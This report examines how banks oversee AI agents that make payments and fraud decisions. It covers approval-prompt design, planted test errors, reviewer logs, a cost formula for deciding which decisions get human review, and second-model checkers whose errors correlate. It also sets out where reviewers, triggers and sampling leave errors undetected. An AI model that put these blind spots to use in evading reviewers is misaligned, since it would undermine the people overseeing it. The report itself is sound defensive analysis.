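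Three people approved the payment that Citibank sent by mistake in August 2020. Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment* reports that some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to give back more than $500 million. The trial court sided with those who refused. Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* (2022) recounts that an appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* lists settlements with all ten lenders that December, more than two years after the payment.

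All three reviewers missed the error because they shared the same mistaken belief about the software. A fourth reviewer with that belief would have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the settings but could see how much money was about to leave the bank might have stopped it.

In the second case, Citigroup caught the error before any money left the bank. In April 2024 it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, as the Financial Times reported the following February. An employee had entered the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the user was supposed to delete. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error. About an hour and a half after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the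 credit some hours later.

The first two employees saw a payment entry, while the third saw its effect on the bank's books. One case cannot prove that this is why the third employee caught the error, but it fits the failed Revlon approvals, where everyone looked at the same settings. The amount was also more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets. No bank should need a person to catch an error that large, because software can reject it, as a hard block did with part of the firm's mistaken trade in 2022.

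### Judging first and seeing the effect

One remedy is for banks to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. In the loan experiment by Green and Chen, this raised the average score from 0.802 to 0.813, closing about half of the gap between people assisted by the model and the model alone. Part of the improvement came from practice, because people who repeatedly compared their own estimates with the model's got better at making their initial estimates.

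For a payment, the reviewer could type in the account number before the screen shows the agent's entry, and software would compare the two. To catch a forged invoice, she would have to take the number from the bank's own record, not the invoice. This takes longer than approving the agent's entry.

Another remedy is to show the reviewer what will happen if she approves, which many prompts don't do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most products show a bare computer command on one line, and that some ask only whether to allow "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged or mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt did not tell them enough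 to decide (some reports fall into both groups).

Citibank's software had the same weakness in the Revlon case. Staff saw a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but not the amount. They already expected some interest to leave the bank, so they learned nothing new from the warning. A message showing the total of nearly $1 billion would have been harder to misunderstand. For the £20 million payment, the screen should show the amount, the account receiving it, the account the bank last used for this supplier, and the date the new account first appeared.

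The evidence that poor prompts do harm is stronger than the evidence that better displays help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The group was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. In earlier rounds of the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A tidy account of the agent's steps may therefore reassure reviewers when they should be checking the result.

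### Time and rotation

Giving reviewers more time is the simplest remedy, and some checks require it, since nobody can telephone a supplier in 96 seconds. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent faults they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. This does not prove that five more minutes would have helped them resolve the faults they missed, because fixing a fault takes time and people who became suspicious probably slowed down. If a bank gives every reviewer ten minutes, some may still review for only 96 seconds.

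Rotation moves reviewers to other work before they stop paying attention. Yu and colleagues recommend it, along with a second look at long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between work with and without the agent so that reviewers keep their skills. Neither paper tests the idea. Rotation can do harm if someone who has never heard of a supplier replaces the employee who knows that its finance director retired in March. Having the same person alternate between reviewing payments and preparing them by hand avoids this and gives her the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

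### Planted errors

The bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by inserting payments it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The payment system must recognize planted payments and refuse to send them even if a reviewer approves them, and the bank needs to test that safeguard before planting any.

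A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 30 out of 50, her measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 72%. The planted errors must also resemble the ones that matter. A reviewer who catches misspelled names may still miss forged invoices, so the bank should report a separate catch rate for each type of error. To measure false overrides, the bank can have a second team investigate the payments she rejected and count how many were genuine.

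Planted errors may also raise the catch rate by making errors less rare. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the bank adds three wrong ones to each day's 300, about 1% of the payments the reviewer sees are wrong, instead of 0.1%. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short visual search sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The improvement between rounds in the programming experiment is consistent with this, although practice may explain some of it.

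The loan experiment seems to contradict this, since people who learned the outcome of each loan did worse than those who did not. This is probably because repayment is partly luck, so one loan's outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was good. A person who rightly estimated a 20% risk and then saw the borrower default might conclude that the estimate was bad, and many participants did start giving extreme answers of 0% or 100%. A planted account number is definitely wrong, so a reviewer who is told whether she caught it learns whether her checking worked.

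Planting errors to test reviewers works better for payments than for loans. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that some decisions, particularly those where fairness is at issue, have no agreed right answer to measure the overseer against. A bank can plant a loan file with a misread cash flow, but it can't easily plant a refusal that all its loan officers would recognize as unfair. For such decisions, it can still compare reviewers with one another. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

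### Approval logs

Planting errors takes effort, so a bank will also want to use the records it already has, such as how long each review took and what the reviewer opened, edited and rejected. If review times fall while the payments become more complicated, or if she stops opening the invoices, she has probably stopped checking.

The bank's log should record how long a payment is open on the reviewer's screen separately from how long it waits for review. In the records that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between submitting code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments fell. A manager who looked only at that figure would have thought that reviewers were being more careful, but the code was probably just waiting longer in the queue.

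How active reviewers appear can also be a misleading sign of whether they catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. People who resolved a silent fault spent 62% of the task not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Cursor movements did not distinguish the two groups, and neither gaze nor heart rate was a reliable guide. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

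The number of rejections is hard to interpret without the agent's error rate. A reviewer who rejects nothing in a month may have an excellent agent or may not be reading. If the bank's own tests show that 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, a month's 6,300 payments should include about 63 errors, and a reviewer who rejected two payments has missed most of them. If the rate is 0.01%, the bank should expect no rejections, and only planted errors will show whether the reviewer is paying attention.

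Logging how reviewers work also changes how they work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to aim for it. If the bank disciplines people for reviews shorter than two minutes, they will leave the payment open for two minutes, and if it rewards rejections, they will reject more genuine payments. It is safer to use the logs to decide when someone needs a break, retraining or a smaller queue.

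The bank can get e from its own tests, and c and f from planted errors and checks on rejected payments, then apply the formula to each kind of payment separately. It may find that its reviewer prevents many errors on changed supplier accounts, where the agent is often wrong and she can call someone, but adds errors on routine monthly bills, where the agent is almost always right. She could then stop reviewing the monthly bills and spend the time on calls.

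## Which decisions to send to a person

A bank can decide whether a person should review an individual decision by comparing what the review would probably save with what it would cost. This turns a general dispute about human approval into a calculation, although some of the numbers are hard to know.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the estimated chance that an output is wrong and L the loss if the bank acts on a wrong one. Without review, the bank expects to lose pL. A reviewer with catch rate c reduces this to p(1 − c)L, but her time costs r. She also wrongly rejects a share f of the right outputs, and each of those false overrides costs K. The expected cost with review is therefore:

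p(1 − c)L + r + (1 − p)fK

This is less than pL when

pcL > r + (1 − p)fK

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. This is the earlier review formula with a monetary cost assigned to the errors.

Suppose a reviewer at a bank catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct outputs. Each review costs $15, and each wrong rejection costs $200 in phone calls and late fees.

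| | Irreversible payment of $50,000 | Card purchase of $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.2% | 1% |
| Loss prevented by review | $60 | $0.48 |
| Cost of review, including false overrides | $16.00 | $15.99 |
| Worth reviewing? | Yes | No |

The decision on the card purchase is five times as likely to be wrong, but reviewing it would waste money even if the reviewer were unpaid. She would prevent only 48 cents in losses per purchase, while her false overrides would cost about $1.

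The result for the large payment depends heavily on p. If the bank believes the chance of error is 0.02% when it is really 0.2%, it will calculate that a $16 review has a benefit of only $6 and release the payment without one. This leaves the bank an average of $44 worse off per payment than if it had paid for the review. The benefit of review equals its cost when p is about 0.053%, or one error in 1,900 payments. The catch rate matters just as much. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, she prevents an average of $10 in losses per payment, and the review is no longer worth $16.

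A bank should review more decisions when reviews become cheaper. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If r fell from $15 to $7.50, the break-even error rate for the $50,000 payment would fall to about 0.028%. But if reviewers accepted the agent's research without checking it, c would fall too, and the bank might gain nothing.

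### What the rule leaves out

The law may require a person to review a decision even when the expected benefit does not justify the $15 cost of a review. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, points to the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. Under it, a firm may let AI decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to check one, only if the decision is "subject to meaningful human intervention".

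The rule can also be unfair. Because L is an amount of money, reviewers will spend their time on errors that affect customers who move large sums, although an $80 purchase may be a poorer customer's food for the week. A bank that wrongly refuses to open an account loses a little profit, while the applicant may be unable to receive wages. The bank should count the customer's loss as well as its own, and compare error rates between groups, since one group's rate can be high even when the average is low.

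The delay from human review is easy to underestimate because a ten-minute review may begin only after three hours in a queue. If the payment system closes during that wait, the delay could cost far more than the reviewer's time.

A bank's own figures also omit losses at other firms. If a large wholesale payment goes astray, the bank expecting it may be unable to make its own payments. An average also hides the difference between losses a bank can survive and losses it can't. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $60 billion also has an expected cost of $60. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, so a bank should use hard limits to rule out that kind of loss.

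### Estimating the chance of error

Most estimates of p start from the model's confidence score. The bank has to check that score's calibration against past cases, as with the loan agent's 90% ratings. If 2% of the payments the model rated 0.2% likely to be wrong were wrong, the bank should use 2% as p for future payments with that rating.

This takes a lot of data when errors are rare. If the true rate is 0.2%, a group of 1,000 payments has a 14% chance of containing no errors. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 5,600 payments without an error to show that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.053%. Until then, it should lean towards reviewing. Skipping the review costs $44 on average if the true rate is 0.2%, while an unnecessary review wastes only about $10 if the true rate is 0.02%. If those are the only two possibilities, the bank should skip the review only if it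 is more than about 80% sure of the lower rate.

In selective prediction, the model handles the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. This is useful only if the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases, but Rabanser and colleagues found that some recent agents poorly distinguished their failures from their successes.

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a bank has 999 old alerts that investigators have already classified as suspicious or innocent. It lists the probability that the model assigned to the right answer for each alert, from highest to lowest, and the 990th is 15%. For each new alert, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a 95% probability to innocent, only that answer remains and the software acts on it. If the model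 assigns 60%, both answers remain and a person decides. As long as new alerts resemble the old ones, the answers kept will include the right one at least 99% of the time.

That guarantee covers all the alerts together. If half of them go to people, all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 2%. If only 1% of alerts are really suspicious, the software could clear every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The bank can fix this by calculating a separate threshold from suspicious alerts alone, but it can't fix the problem of criminals changing their methods, which makes new alerts unlike the old ones.

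All these methods assess only the model, while learning to defer also estimates how well the person would do. If a scan is so smudged that neither the model nor a clerk can read it, sending it to the clerk achieves nothing, however unsure the model is. But a clerk can check a changed account number by telephoning the supplier. Learning to defer in effect estimates c and f for each case, instead of using their averages across all cases.

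### Fifty simulated fraud analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on bank-account fraud, with limits on how many cases each analyst could take. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The study used a million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, and 50 simulated analysts with different skills and biases. It weighted one missed fraud about the same as 19 wrongly refused applicants.

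The fraud model working alone had a total loss of 918. In the simplest form of deferral, software declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this reduced the loss by 16% to 19%, to between 746 and 768.

Extra review capacity hardly helped. When the analysts could review half of the applications instead of a fifth, the loss changed by no more than 14 points and sometimes rose. The additional applications had low fraud scores, so they probably included little fraud. A bank in this position would gain little by hiring more reviewers.

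Alves and colleagues also tried matching cases to analysts by predicting each analyst's mistakes. With the mixed team, this did worse than assigning cases at random, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at spotting them. Matching sometimes did better when the analysts were more predictable. Random assignment helped less with a team that relied heavily on the model's score, reducing the loss only to about 815.

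Deferral had mixed effects on fairness. The model alone wrongly refused applicants in one age group at three times the rate of the other, and models trained on this data tend to treat people over 50 worse. Assigning cases at random to the mixed team widened the gap slightly. One of the matching methods narrowed it slightly when the analysts could take half of the applications. Alves and colleagues think the software had learned that analysts were more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants.

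Because the analysts were simulated, the test is better evidence about ways of assigning cases than about people. The simulated analysts also never got tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue by assuming that a reviewer's accuracy rises at first as she learns and then falls as her workload builds up. Each case the software sends her therefore affects how well she handles the next one. The evidence for this method also comes from simulation, and a bank would have to measure its own reviewers' fatigue before using it.

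When more cases pass the cost test than reviewers can handle, the bank should rank them by the money saved per minute of review. Reviewing the $50,000 payment saves about $59 after subtracting the cost of false overrides, or $5.90 a minute if the review takes ten minutes. Reviewing a $30,000 payment with the same chance of error saves $35, or $8.75 a minute if the review takes four minutes. With 40 minutes left in the day, a reviewer would save $350 by checking ten of the smaller payments and $236 by checking four of the larger ones.

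### Money-laundering alerts

Banks spend much of their anti-money-laundering time on false alarms. Suppose 100 of a bank's million daily transactions involve laundering, and its software flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It will raise 80 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst will find fewer than one real case in every 100 alerts, and people tend to miss things when real cases are that rare.

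The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that tracked follow-up, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The institute has reason to stress these figures because it represents banks and wants lighter rules. The figures also don't show that the other reports were useless. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the cases that American tax investigators recently recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing.

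The time a review takes varies widely. An analyst may close an obvious false alarm in minutes, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a bank survey in which completing one report took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times the official estimate.

Better models can make the workload manageable while missing most of the crime. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical market in which fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them would take almost 30,000 analysts, at 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. A machine-learning model would raise about 255 alerts, enough for 12 to 14 analysts, but it would find only about 3.8% of the laundering.

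From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank let the size of its staff determine how many alerts it raised, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, 2018). When the bank investigated samples of transactions just below its alert limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. It responded by ending the tests. Its parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty. When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it raised another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports.

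U.S. Bank could have ranked alerts by saving per minute to decide which to investigate first. That ranking would not have justified stopping when the bank ran out of staff, because the next alerts were still well worth investigating. A bank in that position needs more analysts or faster reviews.

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, December 2026) reports a test of whether language models could do these reviews. The test gave 14 leading models 79 money-laundering investigations. To pass, a model had to make the right decision about escalating the case and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%. Across all the models, 65% of decisions matched the human analysts', but only 28% of attempts also had an adequate record. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they raised unnecessary ones. Bretton AI,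 which ran the test, sells AI services for this kind of work, so it may benefit from showing that general-purpose models struggle.

Sanctions alerts are simpler, because the analyst only has to decide whether a customer is the person on the list. Huyut gave alerts raised on 12,200 invented customers to three open models that a bank could run on its own computers. A fixed rule that cleared alerts only when the dates of birth conflicted sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to investigators, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the people who really were on the list. The fixed rule seemed to do no better until Huyut found that 21 of the test customers had the wrong kind of birth date, and that the rule missed nobody when they were excluded.

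An unnecessary escalation takes some of an investigator's time, while wrongly clearing a listed person breaks the law. If people review only the alerts that the model escalates, they will never see the listed people it cleared. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only behind a fixed date check, and should escalate every doubt about a name. Even that would miss listed people who raise no alert. Ordinary text matching found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so neither an analyst nor a model would have looked at the others.

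### A second model as checker

A second language model can check every payment for a few cents, which makes r almost zero. Its false overrides still cost money, so even a free checker can do harm on small purchases, as a free reviewer would. For larger payments, the second model's value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that buying two of the best models may not provide much independence.

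Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose that the agent and the checker each get 1% of payments wrong, and that the checker misses an error whenever both are wrong about the same payment:

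| Correlation between errors | Wrong payments that pass both, per 10,000 | Checker's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.26 | 27 | 73% |
| 0.36 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family, using one method of reading true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. Even at 0.26, the bank would expect 27 times as many undetected errors as with independent models. The table slightly overstates the number of undetected errors, because two models that misread an account number in different ways will disagree and reveal the error.

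Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from another model family made little difference. With one method, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. Another method showed no benefit. Their models were wrong much more than 1% of the time, so many of the shared errors were coincidences. At a bank's lower error rates, correlation would account for nearly all shared errors, and a checker from another family might help more.

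Adding more models has diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences too, so the models might do better on questions with clearer answers.

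Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model gets a question wrong, neither voting nor any other way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. All 67 models in that study failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs would predict. In the money-laundering test, all 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so a bank that picked the best model for each case would still have passed only 70%.

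A second model can still be worth having. If it catches 30% of errors in $50,000 payments, it prevents an average of $30 in losses per payment for very little money. The bank should measure that 30% by planting errors, rather than derive it from the model's own accuracy. A program that compares the account number with an independent record may be a better checker, because it doesn't read the invoice.

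### Before, afterwards or on a trigger

The cost test assumes that a person reviews the decision before the agent acts. A bank can also check a sample of decisions afterwards, or let the agent act until some trigger, such as a changed account number, sends the case to a person.

Human review can prevent an irreversible loss only if it happens before the action. Review at that stage also takes the most time, and it delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

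Sampling decisions afterwards delays none of them and lets the bank estimate p, but a small random sample will often miss rare errors. If the bank checks 2% of a month's 6,300 payments and 0.2% of them are wrong, it has only a 22% chance of finding an error. It can find more errors by sampling the riskiest decisions more heavily. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked by risk the claims that two models had both accepted, between 31% and 48% of the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The ranking worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of claim, so the bank should keep part of its sample random. It should also sample cases that raised no alert. U.S. Bank did this but stopped because it disliked the results.

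Escalating only the decisions that set off a trigger saves reviewers' attention, but they won't see errors that don't set it off. Suppose the bank escalates a payment whenever two models disagree. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.26, this exposes about 73% of the agent's errors. If the reviewer catches 60% of those, the bank stops only 44% of the agent's errors. Fraudsters can also learn the triggers and keep their invoices just below them, which is a good reason to hold a few randomly chosen payments too. The bank must also decide what happens if nobody responds. For an irreversible payment, the safe choice is usually to hold it.

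| Kind of decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, with time to wait, such as a large wholesale payment | A person reviews it if it passes the cost test or sets off a trigger | Random sample of the payments that nobody reviewed |
| Reversible, such as a hold on an account | Automatic, unless a trigger sends it to a person | Larger sample, and a quick way for the customer to object |
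| Very fast, such as a card authorization | Automatic within hard limits | Sample of decisions, and an alarm if the refusal rate jumps |

Reversible decisions need a deadline for correcting errors, because a customer whose account is on hold for three weeks may miss a rent payment. In the cost test, L grows each day the error lasts, so a decision that didn't need review at first may need it within days.

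Some decisions, such as approving an instant payment to a new payee, happen too fast for a person to review and cannot be reversed. Checking a sample of payments afterwards will not recover the money. The bank can cap the amount or add a cancellation window, for example by holding first payments to a new account for an hour, although this makes the service worse for honest customers.
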